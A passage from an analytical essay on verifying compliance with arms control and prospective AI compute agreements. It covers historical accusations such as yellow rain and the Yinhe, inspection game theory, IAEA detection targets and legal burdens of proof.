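Kaplow makes an exception for decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug. For these, he recommends weighting the harms and benefits of each outcome by its probability, much as a doctor does when choosing a treatment. A government deciding whether to demand that a suspicious training run stop is in a similar position, so F / (F + M) is a good guide. Negotiators writing a standard into a treaty are in a different position, because every party will read the text and plan around it.

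### What false or unsupported accusations have cost

**Yellow rain.** In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. The evidence, according to *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy* (Tucker 2001), included refugees' accounts of a yellow rain that sickened and killed, classified intelligence, and yellow-spotted leaves on which a laboratory had found the poisons. American intelligence agencies conceded in February 1982 that their evidence of the Soviet role was not scientific proof, but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

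A British government scientist had examined one of the yellow samples under a microscope the month before and found mostly pollen. American officials responded that the attackers had added pollen to carry the poison into people's lungs. In *The Yellow Rain Affair*, Meselson and Robinson (2008) give the simpler explanation that the spots were bee droppings. The pollen came from local plants, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. In March 1984, Meselson, a Harvard biochemist and a leading critic of the charge, watched wild honeybees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of such spots over an acre or more.

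The laboratory evidence also weakened. A US Army laboratory found none of the poisons in 251 environmental samples from alleged attacks, and a British laboratory found none in about 70 samples. Almost all the positive results had come from a University of Minnesota laboratory that had worked with large amounts of the same poisons and may have contaminated its samples.

Nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples from alleged victims tested positive in Minnesota. So did samples from 24 of 146 people in a comparison group, or 16%. A positive test was therefore only about two and a half times as likely from an alleged victim as from someone in the comparison group. If the chance that a person had been exposed was initially put at 10%, a positive test would raise it to about 21%. This calculation is rough because the two groups covered different periods, but it shows how much the weight of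 a positive test depends on the false-alarm rate, which nobody had published when Haig spoke.

Supporters of the charge reasonably replied to the negative tests that the poisons could have broken down in storage. Tucker cites a US Navy researcher who found that they disappeared from the surface of leaves in less than a week. Laos and Vietnam kept a UN team away from the sites, and the team could neither confirm nor dismiss the allegations. The US government never withdrew the charge. It was probably false, and the published evidence did not justify the government's confidence in it.

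The error's direct consequences were modest. An American team spent three years in Thailand re-interviewing refugees and investigating new reports. It examined 36 suspected attacks in one seven-month period and medically confirmed none of them, but the US government never publicly acknowledged the team's negative conclusions. The error probably did more harm to the credibility of later American accusations, some of which were true.

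**Soviet nuclear tests.** The United States also accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on the issue in 1987, recalls that six American agencies split three to three, disagreeing about how to correct seismic readings for the different geology of the American and Soviet test sites. President Reagan broke the tie by declaring a "likely" violation. President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 and better corrections for the geology.

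Hafemeister believes that politics shaped the 1987 decision, because the accusation relieved pressure on Washington to join a complete test ban. If he is right, the people deciding stood to gain from the accusation even if it was false. F, the cost of a false accusation, would then have been negative for them, and they would have accused however low the probability of a violation.

In the summer of 1993, American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. They described the intelligence as firm, but China denied the claim. The ship waited in international waters for about three weeks before docking in Saudi Arabia, where Saudi inspectors searched it with American advisers and found neither chemical. China demanded an apology and compensation. American officials refused, saying they had acted in good faith.

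The search settled the facts within days, but the United States had already made its accusation public and disrupted the voyage, and the episode became a lasting grievance in China. Even a request for access can have a high F if it comes with a confident public accusation.

In 1998, American intelligence agencies suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, which would have broken a 1994 agreement that froze the country's plutonium production. An American envoy called the evidence compelling, but the US government then said only that it had suspicions. North Korea at first demanded $300 million for a visit. It agreed to one in March 1999, while the United States increased its food aid and denied that it was paying for access.

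The American visitors found a large and mostly empty set of tunnels. The State Department concluded that the site, as then laid out, was unsuitable for a plutonium reactor and poorly designed for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. The suspicion had led to months of tension and the loss of some bargaining power, but the 1994 agreement survived. If the United States had abandoned the agreement in 1998 because of its suspicion about the site, it would have given up a working freeze.

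### What missed and late findings have cost

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the programme the convention prohibited. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that also did civilian work. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk was strong evidence of the programme, although the Soviet government blamed the outbreak on infected meat.

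Chayes (2021) notes in *Arms Control and Verification* that remote technology such as satellites could not establish what a laboratory contained, and that East and West could not agree on inspections. Ford (2020) reports in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* that the United States nevertheless declared in 1984 that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989, provided detailed confirmation. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, two decades after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature.

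In 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union, in a single declaration, of running an offensive biological weapons programme and of involvement in the "yellow rain" toxin attacks alleged in Southeast Asia. Anyone persuaded that yellow rain was bee faeces therefore had a reason to doubt the accusation about the weapons programme, which was true.

As far as anyone knows, the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons in war. But the leak at Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and the programme left behind dangerous expertise. As late as 2020, the United States could not conclude that Russia had destroyed or converted everything it inherited from the programme.

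More certainty would probably not have improved the response much in the early 1980s, because few useful responses were available. The convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union could veto any action by the Security Council. The United States would have gained little by leaving the convention, because it had renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. The violation was extremely dangerous, but M was small for every response the convention offered.

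A different Soviet violation shows how leverage can raise M. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of building a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defences. In the late 1980s, it warned that it would sign no more agreements on strategic or space weapons until the Soviets corrected the violation. The Soviet foreign minister then admitted "a clear violation", and by 1991 demolition had begun. Ford, a senior arms control official when he wrote this account, credits American pressure. The thaw between the two countries must also have helped.

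Delay can do harm even when a government eventually reaches the right finding. By Ford's account, in 2008 Russia began flight tests of a missile that the INF Treaty banned. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in 2014. Russia denied it and deployed several battalions of the missile. By the time the United States left the treaty in 2019, it had spent more than a decade observing limits that Russia was breaking.

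### Where the formula comes under strain

The two sides of a dispute will rarely agree on F and M. The accused state suffers most of the harm from a false accusation, so the accuser is likely to underestimate F, while the accused has a strong incentive to exaggerate it. The formula does not specify whose costs to count. For a suspension of benefits, doubling F changes F:M from 3:2 to 6:2 and raises the threshold from 60% to 75%, while halving F lowers the threshold to 43%. This disagreement does not affect the decision if the probability of noncompliance is 97%, but it does at 67%, which is above the 60% threshold and below the 75% one.

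The parties could reduce the problem by agreeing on a threshold for each response when they negotiate the treaty. At that stage, neither knows whether it will be the accuser or the accused, so each has some reason to be fair to both. This works less well when one party can expect to make most of the accusations, as the United States usually could during the Cold War.

As M grows, the threshold approaches zero, and eventually the verifier's report no longer affects the decision. In the data-centre example, a "compliant" report still leaves a 1.2% chance of a violation. If a missed violation is more than about 86 times as bad as a false accusation, the government should act even after that report. It would then punish the other state whatever the verifier reported, and the other state would have no reason to comply.

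A very large M, the cost of missing a violation, supports a low threshold mainly for responses that do an innocent state little harm, such as inspections. Other responses that might prevent a catastrophe can be terrible mistakes themselves. Bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, so F, the cost of acting on a false finding, would be enormous too. Kaplow points out that multiplying the stakes on both sides by ten leaves the threshold where it was. Even for inspections, a threshold of 0.1% would require more precision than any verifier could offer, since nobody can measure error rates that small from a handful of past cases.

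The formula treats each case as if it were the only one, but the risk of a false alarm accumulates over repeated checks. If a verifier checks a fully compliant state every month, with a false-alarm rate of 5% and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46% in the first year and 95% within five years. A government that suspended benefits after every alarm would almost certainly punish a compliant state, probably several times, and that state might then leave the agreement.

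F should include that risk. Suppose each false suspension has a one-in-five chance of ending an agreement whose future is worth 35 units, on the scale where F was 3 and M was 2. F then rises to 10 and the threshold rises from 60% to 83%, so a single alarm no longer justifies suspension. Ignoring a real breach can also end an agreement. If that risk were also one in five, M would rise to 9, the threshold would fall to 53%, and a single alarm would again justify suspending benefits.

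## How the threshold affects the decision to cheat

Kaplow's point that people adjust their conduct to the rule also applies to the data-centre example, which has so far assumed a 10% chance of a violation however the accusing government responds to an alarm. If that government begins to act on weaker evidence, the host gains less from cheating and should cheat less often. The next alarm is then more likely to be false, which may be a reason to demand stronger evidence again. O'Neill calls analysis that ignores these reactions "myopic thinking" and uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on one another, to work out where they settle.

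### The identification curve

O'Neill uses the identification curve to describe the verifier in the game in a way that does not depend on who is using it. Engineers and doctors call this the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the observer demands more or less evidence. Every curve starts at the bottom left, where the observer never accuses anyone and both rates are zero, and ends at the top right, where the observer always accuses and both are 100%. A worthless test follows the diagonal between those corners because it flags the guilty and the innocent equally often, while a perfect test runs straight up the left side and then across the top.

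Suppose the AI verifier in the data-centre example sorted its evidence into three grades, with these invented frequencies.

| Evidence | If the state cheated | If it complied | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| Weak | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| None | 10% | 95% | 0.11 |

A government that accuses only on strong evidence has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If it also accuses on weak evidence, the rates become 90% and 5%, the figures used so far. The hit rate rises by 30 percentage points and the false-alarm rate by 4, so the slope of the curve between these two points is 7.5, which is the likelihood ratio of weak evidence.

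When an observer relaxes its requirement slightly, the hit rate rises by the probability that a cheating state would produce the newly accepted evidence, and the false-alarm rate rises by the probability that a compliant state would. The slope is always the first probability divided by the second. It falls from left to right because the observer uses the strongest evidence first.

Every government that uses the verifier faces the same curve, but the best point on it for each government depends on what it stands to lose and on its prior beliefs. With a 10% prior, a violation is 87% likely given strong evidence and 45% likely given weak evidence. The earlier figure of 67% was an average of the two. A government with a 60% threshold for suspending benefits should therefore suspend them only on strong evidence.

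### O'Neill's game

The game has two players, an observer and an inspectee, and only the inspectee can cheat. Events run in this order:

1. The inspectee learns how much it would gain from cheating without being accused. O'Neill calls this gain A.
2. It decides whether to cheat.
3. The observer, which knows neither A nor the decision, settles how much evidence it will require.
4. It sees the evidence and either accuses or stays silent.

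In O'Neill's first example the outcomes have these values.

| Outcome | Value to observer | Value to inspectee |
|---|---|---|
| Complies, no accusation | 1 | 0 |
| Complies, accused | 0 | 0 |
| Cheats, accused | 0 | −1 |
| Cheats, no accusation | −1 | A |

The observer knows only that A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The observer considers a false accusation and a missed violation equally bad, so its threshold for accusing is 50%.

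O'Neill looks for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing its own after learning the other's. The inspectee's strategy is to cheat if A is above a cutoff, and the observer's is a point on the identification curve. When A is at the cutoff, cheating and complying must be worth the same to the inspectee. At the point the observer chooses, evidence that only just meets its requirement must make the probability of a violation equal to the observer's threshold for accusing. O'Neill proves that exactly one pair of strategies satisfies both conditions.

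He then compares two indicators, each of which reports only "guilty" or "innocent".

| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" signals when the inspectee cheats | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" signals when it complies | 20% | 10% |
| Probability of cheating in equilibrium | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of a violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of a violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |
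| How often the observer accuses after "guilty" | Always | 62% |
| How often the observer accuses after "innocent" | 3% | Never |

With the improved indicator, a cheat has a 76% chance of triggering a "guilty" signal, and the observer acts on 62% of those signals, so the chance of an accusation is 47%. Cheating is then worthwhile only if 0.53 × A is more than 0.47, which means A must be above 0.88, as it is about 12% of the time.

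### Why a better test can leave more doubt

The improved indicator is better in every respect, yet its "guilty" signal leaves the observer less sure that cheating occurred, because cheating is much less likely to begin with. With the original indicator, the odds of cheating before any signal are 8 to 7. A "guilty" signal has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so by Bayes' rule it raises the odds to 12 to 7, or 63%. With the improved indicator, the odds before any signal fall almost ninefold, to 1 to 7.6. Its "guilty" signal has a likelihood ratio of 7.6, about five times as high as the original's, which raises the odds only to even, or 50%.

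After a "guilty" signal, the observer's belief that a violation occurred settles at exactly 50% because that is its threshold for accusing. If the belief were higher, the observer would accuse after every "guilty" signal, and the inspectee would stop cheating. Every "guilty" signal would then be false, so the observer would stop accusing, and cheating would become attractive again. Neither side has a reason to change its behavior only when the observer is indifferent between accusing and staying silent. If the observer considered a false accusation three times as bad as a missed violation, its threshold would be 75%. Its belief after a "guilty" signal would settle there, and the inspectee would cheat 28% of the time instead of 12%.

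Counting the share of accusations that are false would be misleading here too. Working through O'Neill's figures, that share is 38% with the original indicator and 50% with the improved one. But in every 1,000 cases, false accusations fall from 103 to 55, and violations that escape accusation fall from 364 to 62. The observer's average payoff rises from 0 to 0.77. (O'Neill prints 0.73 and 0.89, which do not follow from the payoffs he lists, though they point the same way.)

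The American officials wanted as little ambiguity as possible. The improved indicator deters most of the cheating, but it leaves more ambiguity after an alarm.

The same could happen with a better AI verifier. Suppose its hit rate rose to 99% and its false-alarm rate fell to 1%. If the host still cheated in 10% of cases, a violation would be 92% likely after an alarm. If the host learned of the improvement and cheated in only 1% of cases, a violation would be 50% likely after an alarm. Alarms might then be less conclusive than the government had hoped when it bought the system, but it would be much safer because the host would cheat less often.

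### When a better test means more cheating

In his second example, O'Neill improves an indicator mainly by reducing its false alarms. The chance of a "guilty" signal rises from 44% to 46% for a cheat and falls from 20% to 10% for a compliant inspectee. Cheating nevertheless rises from 12.5% to 14.3%.

This happens because the observer also changes its behaviour. With the old indicator, it sometimes accuses even after an "innocent" signal, and overall it accuses 46.7% of cheats and 23.8% of compliant inspectees. The new indicator makes caution more worthwhile, so the observer almost stops accusing after an "innocent" signal. It now accuses 46.2% of cheats and only 10.3% of compliant inspectees. The inspectee expects this caution and cheats slightly more often.

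With the new indicator, violations that escape accusation rise from 67 to 77 in 1,000 cases, while false accusations fall from 208 to 88. Both players prefer this indicator. The drilling rule in O'Neill's test-ban example would change a seismic network in a similar way. Whether a government should welcome such a change depends on how much worse it considers a missed test than a false charge.

Less surprisingly, an added burden on cheating always reduces it in O'Neill's model if the cheat bears that burden whether or not anyone accuses it. The observer should then demand more evidence. This result lends some support to an argument some people made after the 1979 flash over the South Atlantic, that the sea there was too rough for anyone to choose it for a nuclear test, although one could reply that a state with something to hide would want an unlikely site.

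### Fare dodgers and other inspection games

Game theorists have studied inspections since the early 1960s, when test-ban talks stalled over how many on-site inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three. The survey *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as a statistical test in which someone may be trying to fool the tester.

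The simplest case is a bus system. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models one in which passengers choose whether to pay and the operator chooses how many to check. Suppose the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and a check costs €1.50. Passengers are indifferent about paying when the operator checks 5% of them, because the expected fine (5% of €60) then equals the fare. The operator is indifferent about checking when 2.5% of passengers dodge, because the expected revenue from a check (2.5% of €60) then equals its cost. If the fare doubles, the operator has to check 10% of passengers, but the share who dodge stays at 2.5%. The operator's costs determine how much dodging there is, as the observer's costs determined the level of cheating in O'Neill's first example.

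Wittman (1989) reports in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* that states use better verification technology less often, and the bus model also helps explain why. If ticket inspectors noticed only half of the fare dodgers they checked, the operator would need to check twice as many passengers for the same deterrent effect.

For arms control, Avenhaus first considers an inspector that never raises false alarms. A state then complies if the chance of detection is greater than d / (b + d), where d is its gain from an undetected violation and b is its loss from a detected one. Detection has to be more than 50% likely if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than 75% likely if the gain is three times the loss.

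False alarms make full compliance unsustainable in this model. If the inspector were certain that the state was complying, every alarm would be false, so the inspector would stop verifying and the state would then cheat. In equilibrium, the odds of cheating equal F/M (the harm of a false accusation relative to that of a missed violation) divided by the likelihood ratio of an alarm. For suspending benefits in the data-centre example, that is 1.5 divided by 18, or 1 to 12. The host would cheat in about 8% of cases, the same prior at which the government's decision changed in the earlier calculation.

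### Announcing the threshold in advance

The accusing government can do better if it commits to a rate of suspension before the host state decides whether to cheat. Suppose an undeclared training run that goes unpunished is worth 1 to the host, and a suspension of benefits is worth −1 whether or not it cheated. Without a commitment, the host cheats in one case in 13 and the government suspends benefits after 57% of alarms. Now suppose the government announces, and the host believes, that it will suspend benefits after 60% of alarms. Cheating is then worth −0.08 to the host on average and complying −0.03, so the host always complies. Violations fall from about 8% of cases to none, while false suspensions rise only from 2.6% to 3%.

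Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds a similar effect when inspections are scarce. In a simple case of his model, an inspector has one inspection to use over two months, and the inspected state can break the rules once. The state gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it is caught. The inspector loses 1 from a successful violation and 0.5 from one that it catches. The inspector's best plan is to inspect in the first month with a probability of one-third and otherwise in the second, whether or not it commits to this plan in advance. Without a commitment, the state cheats in the first month two-thirds of the time. If the inspector commits to the plan through a random device that the state can check, such as a roulette wheel, the state does not cheat in the first month. The inspector's average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.33, and the state does no worse. But if the inspection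 takes place in the first month, the state cheats in the second with no risk of being caught.

A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to punish a rival. Since real evidence varies in strength, the government could instead announce how strong the evidence must be for it to punish. The requirement could not be too strict, because in Avenhaus's version the state complies only if the inspector accepts a false-alarm rate above a certain minimum.

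### Would the accuser follow through?

Announcing a threshold works only if the host state believes the accusing government will act on it. O'Neill doubts that the government would. If the threat succeeds, the host never cheats, so every alarm is false. The government must then suspend benefits after alarms it believes to be false, losing 3 units each time, so it would rather make an exception. A host that expects exceptions will start cheating again, and the parties return to the equilibrium without a commitment. O'Neill therefore leaves commitment out of his model and says that anyone who assumes it should identify what would force the government to keep its word.

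An agreement could make the threat of a response believable by requiring an automatic response, or by giving the decision to a body that a false accusation would not harm. Reputation might also help, since a government that checks the same rival every month has a reason to keep its threats believable. Neither solution is reliable when the response is severe. A state can refuse to carry out an automatic penalty, and few governments would leave a valuable treaty over an alarm they thought was false just to protect their reputation.

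Mild responses need much less commitment. For each response, the table shows the lowest prior probability of a violation at which the response is worthwhile after an alarm. It uses the earlier costs and an alarm with a likelihood ratio of 18.

| Response | Threshold after the alarm | Prior probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request access to the data centre | 10% | 0.6% |
| Suspend benefits | 60% | 7.7% |
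| Leave the agreement | 95% | 51% |

A government with even a 1% suspicion of its rival will want to inspect after an alarm, whatever it promised. If the inspection confirms a violation, suspending benefits is also worthwhile. A threat to inspect first and suspend benefits only on confirmation is therefore believable at almost every stage, provided the host has to admit the inspectors and they can tell what happened. The comprehensive test ban doesn't guarantee an inspection, because its Executive Council has to approve one and members may have their own reasons for refusing.

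### Detection targets in nuclear safeguards

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, say that various international safeguards systems already tell the inspected party their procedures in advance. The IAEA's practice, described in its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), is partly similar, in that the agency chooses a false-alarm rate before it runs a statistical test on a plant's nuclear material. It generally sets this rate low, for example at 1%, to limit how many false leads inspectors have to follow. An alarm leads to further investigation, a mild response that the agency has little reason to avoid.

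One such test concerns "material unaccounted for", the gap between what a plant's records say it should hold and what its operator measures. Suppose the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 kg of plutonium, and a state removes 8 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the test would detect the removal 37% of the time. Accepting a 5% false-alarm rate would raise the hit rate to 64%, a move along the same identification curve. Halving the measurement error would produce a better curve, with a 95% hit rate at the original 1% false-alarm rate.

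The agency also decides how many items to check. Its common targets for the chance of detecting a diversion are 20%, 50% and 90%. If a store holds 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a state would have to empty four to obtain 8 kg. The IAEA's formula for the sample size is N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the number of containers, D is the number the state must empty and β is the acceptable chance of missing the diversion. Inspectors would need to check 6, 16 or 44 containers to meet the three targets, if they always recognise an empty one.

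Avenhaus's condition for compliance gives a rough idea of what these targets could deter. If a state faced only one check and no false alarms, a 90% chance of detection would deter it only if its gain was less than nine times its loss from being caught. At a 50% chance, the gain would have to be less than the loss, and at 20%, less than a quarter of the loss. The IAEA does not make this calculation. Its glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", though likely to increase with the agency's ability to detect violations. When the agency analyses how a state could acquire material for a bomb, it does not judge whether the state intends to. This spares the agency from assigning each member a probability of cheating, but it also means that a detection target alone cannot show whether a particular state would be deterred.

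Detection also has to come in time. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, or low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months. It uses such estimates to decide how often to inspect. A 90% chance of finding missing plutonium at the end of the year may be little use as a warning. The same is true of checking a training run's records after the run has ended.

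### What the models leave out

O'Neill's game has one observer, which cannot cheat. In the data-centre example, each government can cheat and accuse the other, so a charge may provoke a countercharge, and their two verifiers may disagree. The game's observer also has to choose between a full accusation and silence. Judging by the table of responses, allowing it to ask for a visit would change the results a great deal. The inspectee similarly has to choose between complying and committing a full violation, so it cannot test the observer with a small violation first.

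Each player is also assumed to know the other's payoffs, except for the inspectee's gain from cheating. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger 1991) considers an observer that is less sure what the other side wants. A government that overestimates how much its rival fears sanctions could demand too much evidence and face more cheating than it expected.

The identification curve may be uncertain too. Seismologists can estimate theirs from past earthquakes and from explosions that nobody was trying to hide. A state that wants to cheat will look for the method that its rival's verifier is worst at detecting, so the hit rate in practice may be well below the one in tests. Publishing the test results could help the state find that method, but keeping them secret could weaken deterrence, because a verifier will not deter a state that does not know about its accuracy or does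 not believe in it.

For these reasons the directions of the effects are more trustworthy than the percentages, and O'Neill did not intend his model to make numerical predictions. The models also apply only to breaches that a state chooses to commit. Avenhaus points out that some passengers without a ticket have left their monthly pass at home, and many of the late declarations Ifft describes are probably similar oversights. A lower threshold will catch more of these oversights, but it can reduce their number only by making states more careful.

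## Who carries the burden of proof

In O'Neill's game, the observer automatically receives evidence as a signal. In a real dispute, someone has to collect it, often from a place that only one side controls, and each side prefers to show only what helps its case. An agreement therefore needs one rule for who must produce evidence and another for who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

### Producing evidence and losing the doubtful cases

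Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different burdens. *Burden of Persuasion in Argumentation* (2020) distinguishes the burden of production, the duty to put forward evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which a party fails to meet if doubt remains. The two can fall on different parties. For example, a defendant who claims self-defence may have to produce some evidence, but the prosecution must then persuade the court that the act was not self-defence.

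An AI agreement could divide the burdens in the same way. After an alarm, the data centre's host might have to hand over its chip records within a week, but would still count as compliant unless the records and the other evidence prove a violation.

The burden of persuasion matters more when the standard of proof is high. On a balance of probabilities, it affects the outcome only in an exact tie. Under the 75% standard in the earlier example, a host with the burden must bring the probability of a violation down to 25%. The outcome therefore depends on who carries the burden whenever the probability is between 25% and 75%, as it is after a single alarm (67%).

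### Why the accuser might have to prove its case

International tribunals generally require whoever asserts a fact to prove it. Between states, this rule also follows from sovereign equality. No state has authority over another, so an accusation alone should not oblige the accused state to open its files.

A rule that required an accused government to prove its compliance would be easy to abuse. Hay and Spier (1997) point out in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* that if defendants have to prove their innocence, a plaintiff with no case may still sue, because the defendant will pay something to avoid the expense of proving it. Similarly, a government could accuse a rival to see inside its laboratories or win a concession on another issue.

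The accused may also be unable to prove a negative. Ifft warns that an international body may know enough to say that a state is in noncompliance but never enough to certify that it complies. Inspectors may have missed a site, come at the wrong time or interviewed the wrong people. He adds that this principle, taken to extremes, would prevent any dispute from ending.

How far a search can clear an accused state depends on whether inspectors know where to look. Suppose a violation is 10% likely and, if there is one, it is equally likely to be at any of 100 listed sites. If inspectors search 90 of them thoroughly and find nothing, the probability falls to about 1%, which should be low enough for almost anyone. Now suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a violating state would have used an unlisted site. Even if inspectors searched all 100 listed sites and found nothing, the probability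 would still be about 2%, and the state could do nothing at those sites to reduce it.

Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, supports the same allocation for a different reason. He finds that a party whose conduct is in dispute has the strongest incentive to behave well when the other party bears the burden of proof. Courts mostly follow this pattern. A plaintiff has to prove that the defendant was careless, but a defendant who says the plaintiff was careless too usually has to prove that. The argument is harder to apply to a treaty if the accuser cannot obtain evidence, because a state that can hide everything has little reason to fear that the accuser will meet its burden.

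### Why the accused might have to clear itself

The accused usually controls the evidence and knows where it is. The operator of a data centre can look up what its chips were doing last March, while a foreign government would have to infer it from satellite images and electricity use. Even with a right to demand documents, an outsider who doesn't know which files matter may have to read them all.

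Courts often shift the burden for this reason. Hay and Spier give the example of American tax cases, in which the tax authority brings the claim but the taxpayer has to produce the evidence, because the taxpayer has better access to his own accounts. Someone sued over a debt has to prove that they paid it, which is easy with a receipt. If a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, the surgeon may have to produce evidence that they took care, both because such accidents rarely happen to careful surgeons and because the patient was unconscious.

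The Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty both require an inspected state to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate its compliance, which is a burden of production. Neither treaty provides that a state is in violation if it makes this effort but fails to demonstrate compliance.

### Formal results on allocating the burden

Hay and Spier analyse a lawsuit in which both sides know what the evidence contains, either can present it at a cost, and the court sees all of it or none. They use "burden of proof" for the burden of production, so the party that has it loses if nobody presents anything. In equilibrium, that party presents the evidence only when it is favourable, and the other party never presents any. The court reaches the right answer either way, which leaves cost as the only reason to prefer one allocation. The accuser should have the burden if:

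probability of a violation × accuser's cost of proving it < probability of compliance × accused's cost of proving compliance

Suppose that 90% of people comply with a rule and that proof costs the accuser 50% more than the accused. The burden should stay with the accuser unless the initial evidence is at least six times as likely to come from a violator as from someone who complied. In the data-centre example, an alarm from the AI verifier is 18 times as likely if the host has violated the rule as if it has complied, so under these assumptions the burden of production should pass to the host after an alarm. Without an alarm, it should stay with the accuser unless proof costs the accuser more than nine times as much as the host.

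Deciding who carries the burden of proof is separate from setting the standard of proof. Hay and Spier imagine that both sides possess an undisputed videotape of the event. If everyone expects the court to rule for the plaintiff when it sees no tape, an innocent defendant will always show it. The court can therefore conclude that a defendant who does not show it is guilty, whether it requires 1% certainty or 99%. In a companion article, Hay also considers the stakes and the social cost of a wrong decision.

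Shin (1994), in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion*, drops the assumption that both sides have the evidence. His arbitrator sees only what the parties choose to submit and cannot tell how much either of them knows, so a silent party may be hiding evidence or may have none. The arbitrator therefore has to base the rule on how well informed each side is likely to be, and should place more of the burden on the better-informed side.

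A simplified example shows why. Suppose one record would settle whether the host carried out an undeclared training run. The host has this record with probability h and the accuser has it with probability a. Neither can forge it, and each will produce it only if it helps. If the host cheated and nobody produces the record, the accuser must lack it, which has a probability of 1 − a. If the host complied and nobody produces it, the host must lack it, which has a probability of 1 − h. So:

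likelihood ratio of silence = (1 − a) / (1 − h)

If the host has a 90% chance of holding the record and the accuser has a 20% chance, silence from both sides is eight times as likely after a violation as after compliance. That silence would raise the probability of a violation after an alarm from 67% to 94%. If the two sides are equally likely to hold the record, silence doesn't change the probability.

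Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, find the same tendency in a model of negligence suits. In one example, the basic file is 1.7 times as likely to arise if the defendant was careless as if the defendant was careful. Further evidence may exist, but neither side submits any. If the defendant had an 80% chance of access to that evidence and the plaintiff 60%, the ratio rises to about 3 and the defendant should lose. If those chances are reversed, the ratio falls to slightly below 1 and the defendant should win on the same file.

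They also find that when both sides are well informed, a presumption in either direction can sustain itself. If everyone expects a silent host to lose, compliant hosts will produce their records, so silence will be evidence of guilt. Compliant hosts won't bother if everyone expects silence to do no harm, and silence will then be only weak evidence. Negotiators therefore have a reason to write the presumption into the agreement, so that the parties don't have to guess it during a crisis.

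An adjudicator can instead announce partway through a case how it will rule unless more evidence arrives, as German judges are allowed to do. The OPCW's 90-day demand to Syria was similar. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that hearing two opposing parties works better than having the arbitrator investigate alone, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can place the burden of proof well.

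### When clearing oneself exposes secrets

These results come from civil courts, and several of their assumptions may not hold between states. An accuser often does not know what the accused's files contain. A state can show part of its evidence and hold back the rest. Records can be forged, which is why Daley's proposal calls for tamper-evident ones. Often no neutral court has the power to order a state to hand over documents.

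The most doubtful assumption is that showing the evidence would harm the accused much less than losing the case would. The records that would clear a data centre might also reveal how its owner trains its models. A compliant host may therefore refuse to show them, and the accuser cannot tell its refusal from a guilty host's.

If a compliant host that holds the decisive record would keep it secret half the time, the probability that a compliant host says nothing rises from 10% to 55%, and the likelihood ratio of silence falls from 8 to about 1.5. After an alarm and no reply, the probability of a violation would then be 74%, but a government that ignored the host's interest in secrecy would put it at 94%.

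Secrecy also affects Hay and Spier's comparison of costs. In the data-centre example, the burden should return to the accuser after an alarm if clearing itself would cost the host more than twice what an investigation would cost the accuser. If the host values its secrets more than winning the case, it will not disclose them wherever the burden lies, and putting the burden on it will only produce false findings.

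Emons and Fluet (2019), in *Strategic communication with reporting costs*, study two opposed parties who both know the truth and can each prove it at a cost. Some facts never come out because revealing them would not change the decision enough to be worth the cost. The decision-maker can then do better by committing in advance to a ruling if the parties stay silent, even if that ruling would not be the best guess once they do. Refusing to hear one party can also help, since it puts the whole burden on the other.

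Concerns about secrecy have influenced which inspection rules states will accept. According to *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, some in business and defence worried that inspectors checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention would learn commercial and military secrets. Negotiations on an inspection system failed in 2001. The chemical industry had raised similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention, but years of consultations and trial visits led to rules it could accept. Under these rules, an inspected state may shroud equipment or restrict access to protect secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern another way. A state can therefore clear itself while revealing less, which makes a flat refusal more suspicious.

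### The Corfu Channel rule

In its first contentious case, the International Court of Justice dealt with a dispute in which one state controlled the evidence. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not show who had laid the mines or produce direct evidence that Albania knew about them.

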